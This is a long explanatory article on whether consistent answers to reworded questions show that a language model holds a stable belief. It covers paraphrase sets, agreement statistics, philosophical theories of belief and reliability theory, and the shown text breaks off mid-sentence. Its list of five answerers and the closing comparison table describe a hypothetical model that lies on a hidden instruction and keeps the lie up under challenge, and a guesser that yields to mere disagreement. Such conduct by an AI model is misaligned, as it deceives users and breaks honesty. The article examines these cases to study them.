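# Paraphrase consistency as evidence that a language model holds a stable belief

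## The question, and how agreement across rewordings is measured

Paraphrase consistency is the degree to which a language model gives equivalent answers when asked the same question in different words. Researchers measure it to find out how dependable a model is. Some also take it as a sign that the model believes its answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, for example, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compare the method to cross-examining a witness, whose testimony is more credible if it stays the same when the question is reworded. The method is attractive because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Whether it can reveal a belief depends on what else could make the answers agree.

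Take the proposition (what a sentence is about, whatever words express it) that the Weisshorn, a mountain in the Swiss Alps, is higher than the Matterhorn. It is true, by less than 30 metres. Suppose someone puts it to a chat model in eight wordings, each in a fresh conversation:

1. Is the Weisshorn higher than the Matterhorn?
2. Does the Weisshorn exceed the Matterhorn in altitude?
3. Is the Weisshorn's summit at a greater elevation than the Matterhorn's?
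4. Does the Weisshorn reach further above sea level than the Matterhorn?
5. Is it true that the Weisshorn has a higher summit than the Matterhorn?
6. Would a climber on top of the Weisshorn be higher up than one on top of the Matterhorn?
7. In metres above sea level, does the Weisshorn beat the Matterhorn?
8. The Weisshorn is higher than the Matterhorn: yes or no?

The model answers "Yes" eight times. At least five different things could lie behind that.

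- The model has a stable belief, meaning a state that makes it treat the proposition as true across wordings, contexts and uses, and that changes for evidence and not for phrasing.
- The model is guessing, and the guess repeats. It has nothing to go on beyond a slight lean towards "Yes", and the same lean decides every answer.
- The model follows a surface cue. All eight wordings invite a yes or a no, and all name the Weisshorn first. A model that tends to say "Yes", or to favour whichever mountain comes first, would answer the same way about any two mountains. Such a tendency is a shared surface bias.
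- The model recites a script. Training rewarded a stock reply to this question, and anything close enough to the question sets it off, with no connection to how the model handles the two heights in other tasks.
- The model keeps up a lie. It has the Matterhorn down as the higher mountain and asserts the opposite each time, perhaps because an instruction that the user cannot see tells it to.

The lie also involves a stable belief, but in the opposite of what the model asserts.

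The eight answers directly establish only that the model agrees with itself across the rewordings. Their accuracy depends on the mountains' actual heights. If the Matterhorn were the higher one, the answers would agree just as perfectly and all be wrong. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, or states for it, and a model can say "Yes" eight times at 55% or at 99%. Honesty is the match between what a model asserts and what it believes, so a model can be honest while holding a false belief, or lie by giving a correct answer it doesn't believe.

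### Resampling and rewording

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each prompt x therefore fixes a probability distribution over whole replies, which Wu and colleagues write as P(Y | x). The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 40% at temperature 1, the split at temperature 0.5 is 69 to 31, and the probability of "Yes" approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

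A guess can repeat across rewordings when the model is sampled at temperature 0. If a model has a 60% probability of answering "Yes", eight independent draws at temperature 1 all come out "Yes" less than 2% of the time. At temperature 0, it answers "Yes" all eight times, even if that probability is only 51%, as long as no rewording pushes it below 50%. Unanimity on yes/no questions is common. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that strong models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered rephrased yes/no questions almost entirely one way, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split.

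Drawing several answers to one fixed wording measures self-consistency. Changing the wording measures something else, and the two can come apart completely. Imagine one model that says "Yes" half the time to every one of the eight wordings, and another that always says "Yes" to four of them and always "No" to the other four. Both say "Yes" half the time overall. Anyone who repeats a single wording will find the first model erratic and the second perfectly steady, and only a change of wording exposes the second. Statisticians express this by splitting the total variance of the answers in two:

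total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

All of the first model's variation falls in the first term, and all of the second model's falls in the second. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) divides a model's uncertainty in the same way, into sampling uncertainty and paraphrase uncertainty. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, treats the effect of phrasing as outside the scope of any audit that repeats one prompt.

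To separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling, an experiment has to hold one fixed while varying the other. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one wording under ten random seeds, then runs 30 variants of the prompt at temperature 0. An experiment that runs each wording once at a temperature above 0 mixes the two effects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each wording once and therefore call their estimate of the wording effect an upper bound.

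Models usually score higher on consistency when the same wording is resampled than when the question is reworded. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), GPT 5.5 gave consistent replies to 97.0% of 270 questions over ten runs of the same wording, Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% and Claude 4.7 to 92.2%. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, tried both methods on the same questions. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 82% when they asked one wording at several temperatures and 54% when they reworded the question. But *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of questions about bird flu, found GPT-5 slightly more consistent across five reformulations than across 30 repeats of one prompt, on 13 of 15 questions. Those reformulations added different instructions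 to reason step by step, which may have made the replies more consistent.

### Making a paraphrase set

A paraphrase set is a group of wordings meant to express the same proposition with the same polarity, so that one answer is right for all of them. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, the first large collection of such sets for this purpose, which was compiled by hand. Each fact in it has a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Homeland*, "originally aired on" and Showtime. For each relation, experts gathered sentence patterns ("X originally aired on Y", "X premiered on Y") from earlier collections and Wikipedia, added their own, and discarded any they could not agree on. This left 328 patterns for 38 relations. A program inserts different subjects into these patterns to cover more than 20,000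 facts. Graduate students judged a sample of pairs of wordings and confirmed 95.5% as paraphrases.

Templates don't help when every question in a benchmark has its own wording, so researchers have another model write the paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and kept the answer options in their original order. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates, following cues such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". The researchers dropped candidates that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since a near-copy tests very little. A model judge then had to confirm that both questions asked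 for exactly the same information, and a second model, built to detect whether one sentence follows from another, had to find that each question followed from the other. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed with this pipeline 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Romanou and colleagues apply a looser test, under which a change preserves meaning if it keeps the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. That is enough for a study of accuracy, but it could be too loose for a study of belief, because different propositions can share an answer. For example, the Matterhorn and the Weisshorn are both higher than the Eiger, but a model's "Yes" when asked about the Weisshorn is no evidence of what it believes about the Matterhorn.

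### Scoring agreement

The standard score, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, is the share of agreeing pairs. Eight wordings form 28 pairs, and the score is the fraction of those pairs in which both wordings got the same answer. In general, if k wordings produce n(a) copies of each answer a, the score is the sum of n(a) × (n(a) − 1) over all answers, divided by k × (k − 1). A stricter score is the all-agree rate, the fraction of questions on which every wording got the same answer. Some studies also report the share of wordings that got the commonest answer. The three behave quite differently on the same data:

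| Split of eight yes/no answers | Agreeing pairs | Share of commonest answer | All agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| 7–1 | 75% | 88% | no |
| 6–2 | 57% | 75% | no |
| 5–3 | 46% | 63% | no |
| 4–4 | 43% | 50% | no |

With two possible answers and eight wordings, the share of agreeing pairs cannot fall below 43%, however inconsistent the model's answers are. The all-agree rate has a different weakness because it depends on how many wordings the researcher tried. If each rewording had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, 86% of questions would keep the same answer across five rewordings and 54% across twenty. Lunardi and colleagues likewise found that the proportion of questions with a single answer fell with every paraphrase they added.

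Neither score allows for agreement by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two answers would match if they were unrelated, and researchers estimate it from how often each answer occurs across all the questions. Suppose observed agreement is 80%. With two options in equal use, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. With a thousand options in equal use, chance agreement is 0.1% and kappa is 0.80. To see why kappa differs, suppose a model has a fixed answer to some questions and picks at random, separately for each wording, on the rest. With two options, it reaches 80% agreement if it has a fixed answer to only 60% of the questions, because half the pairs on the remaining 40% match by chance. With a thousand options, almost no pairs match by chance, so the model must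 have a fixed answer to nearly 80% of the questions.

The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 21 models used as graders on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. A grader with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. But kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. If a model says "Yes" to 90% of all questions, chance agreement is 82%, and observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports the same kappa for two sets of ratings of legal summaries that matched exactly 78.6% of the time. If a model says "Yes" to everything, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is reasonable because its answers carry no information about the questions. But establishing this requires a varied collection of questions, because chance agreement cannot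 be estimated from the eight answers about the Weisshorn alone.

What the score compares also matters. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compare grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) rather than answers, so a model that names two different wrong cities under two wordings counts as consistent. This is harmless for measuring accuracy, but a test of stable belief needs to detect that change of answer.

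### From ParaRel to current models

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They allowed only plausible candidates for each relation, such as cities for a birthplace, which makes agreement easier. The best model, BERT-large, still gave the same answer to both wordings in only 61.1% of pairs, ranging from 92% for capital cities to 44% for owners of companies and other things. They also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was right 23% of the time and 100% consistent, so a perfect consistency score on ParaRel doesn't require any information about the subject.

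Consistency increased slowly with model size. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, tested Meta's LLaMA models on a corrected version of ParaRel and found consistency of 67% for the smallest and 71% for one about nine times its size.

Lunardi and colleagues applied the test to ordinary benchmarks. Averaged over 34 models and six benchmarks, roughly 70% to 85% of questions got the same answer for the original and all five paraphrases. Between 2% and 6% got three or four different answers, out of four options. Consistency and accuracy rose together among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51). This may be because some weak models pick the same option number whatever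 the question. Four of the weakest have identical accuracy on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if each did this.

Faghih and colleagues later tested 13 models under harder conditions, asking for free answers instead of a choice among options, with sampling switched off. In the worst case, a small model on one benchmark, 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. For GPT-4.1 the proportion was 30% on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and 8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Average accuracy concealed most of this inconsistency. On one benchmark, a small Qwen model had exactly the same accuracy on the original questions as on the majority verdict over their rewordings. The two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy losses in *Brittlebench* could likewise understate how many answers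 changed. Its worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by only 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured GPT-5.5's and Claude Opus 4.5's agreement and accuracy item by item on financial questions. It used ten kinds of change, including paraphrase, with three variants of each. About 90% of items scored at least 0.8 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. In that group 6% of the answers were wrong, compared with 34% in the rest, so agreement helped predict accuracy. But the consistent group was so large that it still contained 60% of all the errors. Under paraphrase alone, GPT-5.5 was consistent and wrong on 5.3% of items and Claude Opus 4.5 on 6.4%.

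### Faulty paraphrases and faulty graders

Some of the disagreement in these studies comes from the paraphrases rather than the models. "Does the Weisshorn tower over the Matterhorn?" looks like a ninth wording of the question about the two mountains, but the correct answer is "No", because the Weisshorn is only 28 metres higher. The score would count that answer as an inconsistency. *Say It Another Way* (2025) warns that apparent sensitivity to wording may come from flawed paraphrases, and proposes checking that each one follows the instructions for writing it, keeps the meaning, and resembles something a real user might type.

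One bad paraphrase can spoil a whole set, so if one in twenty changes the meaning, 23% of sets of five contain at least one. Lunardi and colleagues saw answers vary on 15% to 30% of questions, and their checks on the paraphrases were mostly indirect, so bad paraphrases could explain some of that variation. They can hardly explain all of it, because a shift in meaning doesn't always change which of four options is best. Faghih and colleagues provide a better test, since they repeated their analysis of school mathematics problems with a second, stronger model also judging whether the paraphrases were equivalent. The share of problems on which the original verdict differed from the majority verdict fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 12.7% for GPT-3.5. They conclude that their findings hold under stricter filtering. That is true for GPT-3.5,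 but for the two stronger models a third to a half of the disagreement disappeared when the doubtful paraphrases were removed.

Even hand-made sets contain such faults. Hagström and colleagues found that ParaRel has some facts with two recorded answers (the SNES-CD, a games console, is listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo) and some templates that produce odd English, such as "died at Edinburgh". They also criticized its grading, which compares answers letter by letter, so "Glasgow" and "Scotland" count as a disagreement about where someone was born. Raj and colleagues make the same objection for longer replies, since "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would count as a disagreement. Their version of the formula counts a pair as agreeing if the two replies have equivalent meanings, even if the words differ.

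Most of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompt wording can come from a rigid grading method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 science questions under 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. When a program scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the listed options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a point. They conclude that sensitivity to the prompt is largely an artifact of grading, but their human check found more sensitivity than this suggests. On a sample of 50 of these questions, people found Gemma-2 uniformly right or uniformly wrong under all 12 versions for 86%, so its correctness varied on the other 14%.

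Model graders can also change their verdicts when the grading prompt is reworded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models choose between pairs of replies under two equivalent grading prompts. The preferred reply stayed the same on only eight of ten questions for one model and seven of ten for the other. The sample is tiny, but the result shows why Faghih and colleagues accept a grade only when at least three of four judges agree. A yes/no question like the one about the Weisshorn doesn't need a model grader, because a program can read the answer without error. But it allows only two answers, and all eight wordings have the same format, so a lean towards "Yes" is enough to produce perfect agreement.

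## What counts as a stable belief

A tendency to answer "Yes" and a belief about the Weisshorn can produce the same eight answers. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how their effects would differ. Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Someone who believes that proposition should therefore accept it in either language. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires, and so about how strongly eight matching answers count as evidence of it.

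### Dispositions, interpretations and representations

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be prone to act and react as though it were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believers tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is anyone disposed to behave, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever goes on in their brain.

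Because nobody knows whether language models feel anything, Schwitzgebel defines a reduced notion for them, written "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model has a belief* in a proposition if it meets roughly five conditions:

- It consistently asserts the proposition when someone asks about it directly.
- It often asserts the proposition when another topic makes it relevant.
- It rarely denies the proposition or claims not to know.
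- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.
- These dispositions stay fairly stable unless new evidence appears.

A paraphrase set tests only the first condition and part of the third, so eight matching answers would not show that a model meets the rest. One stray "No" would not rule out a belief either, because the conditions are deliberately loose. Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that there are in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. A model that answers "Yes" to six of eight wordings could be such a case.

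Schwitzgebel judged in early 2025 that language models met the conditions for belief about commonly known facts, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt.

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if ascribing that belief helps an observer make sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett's version emphasises prediction. If someone boards up her windows and stocks up on food, an observer who supposes that she believes a hurricane is coming can explain these actions and predict what she will do next. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. On either version, consistent answers to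 rewordings of a yes/no question add little evidence of belief, because "the model answers 'Yes' to questions like this" explains them just as well. A belief becomes the better explanation when it predicts many different kinds of behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) looked for such behaviour in games and found the evidence suggestive but not decisive.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned interpretationism into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, three questions asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. The researchers assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1,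 lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision they fitted the equation

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

with β above zero, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They then inferred z from the likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, and the other way round. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models scored much lower.

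A tendency to say "Yes" doesn't help a model in this test, because its answers have to vary with the case. The test can't exclude every cue, though. If a model reacted to how alarming a patient's description sounds, all 16 answers would still rise and fall together. Smolin and Wilder made this explanation less likely by fitting the equation on two fields and using it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions still worked well for the best models. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call z a belief.

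Their experiment also shows why inconsistent answers don't rule out a belief. They posed the same decision in three ways: act if the probability is above one third, act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. These are equivalent for anyone maximizing the average payoff. Weaker models often needed a higher z to take the bet, while the strongest model they examined in this way, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little such effect. But even the weaker models' answers rose with z in every version, so some of the inconsistency arose when the models turned a belief into an answer.

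### Conditions for an internal representation

A third view, representationalism, holds that to believe a proposition is to store it in some form and use it in reasoning and deciding. Agreement across rewordings is weak evidence of this, because the model could produce each "Yes" by a separate process. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. They assume that researchers have found a candidate representation and a way to decode from it whether the model has marked a sentence as true.

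- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise they can't help explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic and probability theory, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- Uniformity: the same representation, decoded in the same way, works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
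- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a researcher flips the model's internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was using that mark.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions can each be met to different degrees. A paraphrase test bears on only one of them, coherence, and covers only part of it. In their example, a model should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup." Coherence also requires a model that is confident in a proposition to reject its negation. The conditions apply to what a decoder extracts from inside the model, while a paraphrase test compares finished answers, so the test provides only indirect evidence even of coherence.

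A model can also easily be coherent without having beliefs. It might track whether most Westerners accept a sentence, or whether the sentence is easy to verify online. Both properties often coincide with truth and change little when the sentence is reworded. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore combine coherence with the other conditions. They had found that early probes for truth inside models failed on negated sentences.

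*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* casts doubt on whether anyone can find a model's stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Everything in a prompt can influence the reply, so even a clever prompt can't elicit an answer that is independent of the conversation. This affects paraphrase sets too, because a technical wording and a casual one suggest different readers. A model might reasonably answer the casual one with a rounder number, and a strict grader would count that as an inconsistency.

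### Objections to ascribing beliefs at all

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth, at least sometimes, as a by-product. Similarly, representing the heights of mountains may help a system predict text about them. The reply shows only that prediction and belief are compatible. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that whether any particular model has beliefs is an empirical question.

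Critics also object that a model trained on text has no contact with the things its words describe. One reply is that words get their reference from the community that uses them. People who have never been to Switzerland can talk about the Matterhorn, and perhaps a model can too. Another reply is that a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. The objection is also weaker for language agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and act on their surroundings. *AI Wellbeing* argues that almost all the theories of belief it considers allow such agents to have beliefs.

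Shanahan's role-play view is harder to set aside, because it offers a different explanation of consistent answers. On this view, a chatbot plays a character, and its replies are what that character would say. An actor playing a flat-earther can deny that the Earth is round in eight different wordings without believing a word of it. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, accept this picture and make it measurable. They compute a score from a model's answers and say that the model shows a trait consistently if the score varies little from sample to sample. Coherent belief is one such trait. They ask the model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that says "Yes" to the first two should say "Yes" to the third. (Hase and colleagues, who study how to change a model's beliefs, test entailment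 in a similar way.)

Defining belief by a model's answers describes the behaviour of the character it plays, without any claim about what goes on inside the model. But belief then becomes whatever the model says under questioning. If someone instructs a model to lie and it does so consistently, the lie counts as its belief, so the definition cannot distinguish honesty from consistency. Ward and colleagues concede that question-answering gives only a narrow view of belief.

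A model may also hold a belief only within a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model that reasons before answering could therefore give different answers to two wordings of a question because it happened to reason differently each time.

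### Non-attitudes

Survey researchers faced a similar problem before language models existed. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey that put the same political questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many respondents changed sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. In a 1964 essay, Converse concluded that the public was divided into people with a firm opinion and people who had none and answered more or less at random. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes.

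He also checked whether the people who changed sides between the first two interviews were answering at random. If they all were, their second answers should not help predict their third. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, he found almost exactly that.

In 1975 Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued that unreliable questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 40% of people have a fixed opinion while 60% choose at random each time. Then 70% give the same answer in any two interviews, and 55% give the same answer in all three. Suppose instead that everyone has a fixed opinion, but the question is so vague that each answer has only an 82% chance of matching it. The figures are again about 70% and 55%. Converse's check can't distinguish the two cases, because in both, people who changed sides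 once have a 50% chance of changing again. When Achen estimated the errors in the answers and corrected for them, he found that the underlying opinions were very stable. Well-informed people's answers contained almost as much error as everyone else's, which suggested that the questions were at fault.

Researchers can ask a language model a question far more than three times. In the example, eight interviews would be enough to tell the two explanations apart. If 60% of people were tossing coins, about 40% of respondents would give the same answer all eight times. If everyone had an opinion and the question were vague, only 20% would. The same reasoning applies to asking a model many questions, each worded eight ways, if errors on different wordings are independent. Achen's point also applies to the paraphrase studies, since faulty paraphrases can make a model look inconsistent.

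Converse could recognize non-attitudes only because people without opinions gave varying answers. A language model can repeat a guess every time at temperature 0, so although unstable answers can be a sign that a model has no belief, stable answers are a much weaker sign that it has one.

### Stability when other information arrives

A rewording tells the model nothing new about the mountains, so it should leave a belief alone. New information sometimes ought to change it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up alongside other things the model accepts or has not ruled out. For a believed proposition P, they define graded belief stability as

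γ(P) = (number of propositions x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of propositions x)

Here x ranges over every other proposition in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability that counts as belief. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.75 to the Weisshorn being higher than the Matterhorn, t is 0.5, and there are four other propositions to consider:

| Other proposition (x) | Probability that the Weisshorn is higher, given x | Above 0.5? |
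|---|---|---|
| The Weisshorn is in Switzerland | 0.75 | yes |
| The Matterhorn is on the Italian border | 0.75 | yes |
| The Weisshorn is 4,506 metres high | 0.80 | yes |
| The Matterhorn is 4,578 metres high | 0.20 | no |

The belief survives three of the four propositions, so γ is 0.75. The last proposition is false (the Matterhorn is 4,478 metres high), but this model hasn't ruled it out. If another model also gave the Weisshorn 0.75 but had ruled out the false height, only the first three rows would apply and γ would be 1. The two models could still answer all eight rewordings identically.

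Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. They estimated the probabilities by giving the models sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applying a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. They checked how well a belief's own probability predicted its stability. The median R², the share of variation in stability that this probability explained, was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words. The belief's own probability therefore left more than half the variation unexplained.

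Some of that variation may have little to do with evidence. Most pairs of statements about cities are unrelated, and a rational believer's view of where Oslo is shouldn't depend on where Surat is. Yet average stability for cities was typically 0.88, so about one added statement in eight pushed a belief below the threshold. Many of these failures probably occur because the extra text distracts the model, rather than because its beliefs conflict.

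The researchers also tested whether γ predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model for a true-or-false judgement, and then had a simulated user disagree three times. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 10 of the 12 models in each subject, or 30 of the 36 settings. The effect was often too small to measure well, and the 95% confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 settings. Becoming more confident also counted as movement, so the result doesn't show that less stable beliefs were more often abandoned. Dies and colleagues also point out that high stability isn't always good, because a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would score highly.

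Two equal beliefs can also rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads. After k heads in n tosses, the standard estimate of the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second to only 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to measure this weight of evidence in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a full record of tosses or a summary of the counts, which should be worth the same. Then they added new tosses and calculated how many of these the earlier evidence was worth to the model. Sixty-four earlier tosses should be worth 64 new ones, but depending on the model, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a record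 and between 9 and 151 as a summary. Six models could be compared in cases where the record and the summary produced the same current estimate. In five of them, the two estimates then responded differently to the same 16 new tosses, by factors of 1.6 to 2.5. Larger models did no better. When the model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, though, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form.

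The record and the summary are effectively two wordings of the same evidence. A paraphrase test that compared the current estimates would show perfect agreement and fail to detect the difference. The experiment used evidence supplied in the prompt, so the results may differ for facts learned in training.

In twenty questions, the model has to stick to a choice it has never written down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and then answer yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, although a model grader found no contradictions in its answers. The drift was no longer a problem when the chosen item appeared in the conversation.

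This fits the role-play view, since the character's secret seems to be settled only when someone asks for it. It is weaker evidence about factual beliefs, because the height of the Matterhorn was fixed before the conversation and is reflected in the training data, while the secret number existed only in the game. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024 and 2025. Still, GPT-4o's answers were consistent with one another even though nothing stable produced them.

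### Telling five kinds of answerer apart

Reciting a script may be the hardest alternative to distinguish from knowledge, because a script can be quite general. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognized that something was wrong, and five changes of wording made no difference. They also, correctly, became far more willing to accept the sentence when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud. But when the researchers asked what state of mind might lead a speaker to say the sentence, the models' answers didn't match what they themselves would say in that state. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a known puzzle, Moore's paradox, and applying its rule. The models knew something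 about these sentences, but their judgements don't seem to have come from reasoning about the speaker.

Four other tests can separate the possibilities better than a ninth rewording of the question about the Weisshorn. The first is to ask the complement, "Is the Matterhorn at least as high as the Weisshorn?" The second is to check a consequence by asking which of the two mountains a climber should choose to stand on the higher summit. In the third, a user simply disagrees with the answer, and in the fourth, a user presents a credible new survey in which the Matterhorn is higher. The table shows what each kind of answerer would typically do after saying "Yes" to the original question. A real model may combine several of these kinds, and a careful liar would match the knower in the first three tests.

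| | Rewording | Complement | Consequence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knower | "Yes" each time | "No" | Weisshorn | Keeps the answer when the user merely disagrees; revises it for the survey |
| Guesser | Repeats "Yes" at temperature 0; varies at higher temperatures | Either answer | Either mountain | Often gives way, with or without evidence |
| Cue-follower | "Yes" while the cue is present | "Yes" again, if the cue is the yes/no format or the order of the names | Whichever mountain the cue favours, such as the first named | Follows the cues in the challenge, whatever the evidence |
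| Script-reciter | "Yes" while the question resembles the script | "No" only if the script covers this form | Weisshorn only if the script covers this use | Repeats the script or a stock apology, whatever the evidence |
| Liar | "Yes" each time | "No", if careful | Weisshorn if it sees the connection; otherwise Matterhorn | Keeps up the lie while the reason for lying remains |

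## What reliability theory says about a set of rewordings

A set of rewordings works much like a short psychological test in which several items ask about the same thing. Psychologists have studied the reliability of such tests since the early 1900s, when Charles Spearman worked out how to allow for measurement error. They built the standard framework, classical test theory, to compare people. A researcher can apply it to a language model by treating propositions as the people and wordings as the test items. If the researcher asks the model about many pairs of mountains, using the same eight wordings for each pair, the theory describes how reliably the answers distinguish one pair from another.

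### True scores and errors

Score each "Yes" as 1 and each "No" as 0. Classical test theory splits every observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average score the model would get if the measurement were repeated forever. E is the error, the difference between a particular score and that average. Despite its name, the true score need not match the facts or the model's belief. If a model favours whichever mountain comes first, and every wording names the Weisshorn first, the bias recurs in every measurement and becomes part of T. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, makes the same point about biases learned from training data, which push scores in the same direction every time, so reliability can stay high.

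T also depends on what the researcher repeats. If the wording stays fixed, its effect is the same each time and counts as part of the true score. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how large this effect can be. They had a Qwen model choose the better of two replies under 48 wordings of the grading prompt. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same prompt would disagree fell from 35% to under 1%, but the variation between wordings rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. A researcher who repeated only one prompt would have found the judge most reliable at temperature 0, where its verdicts depended most on the wording.

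Errors are unrelated to true scores, so the variances add up:

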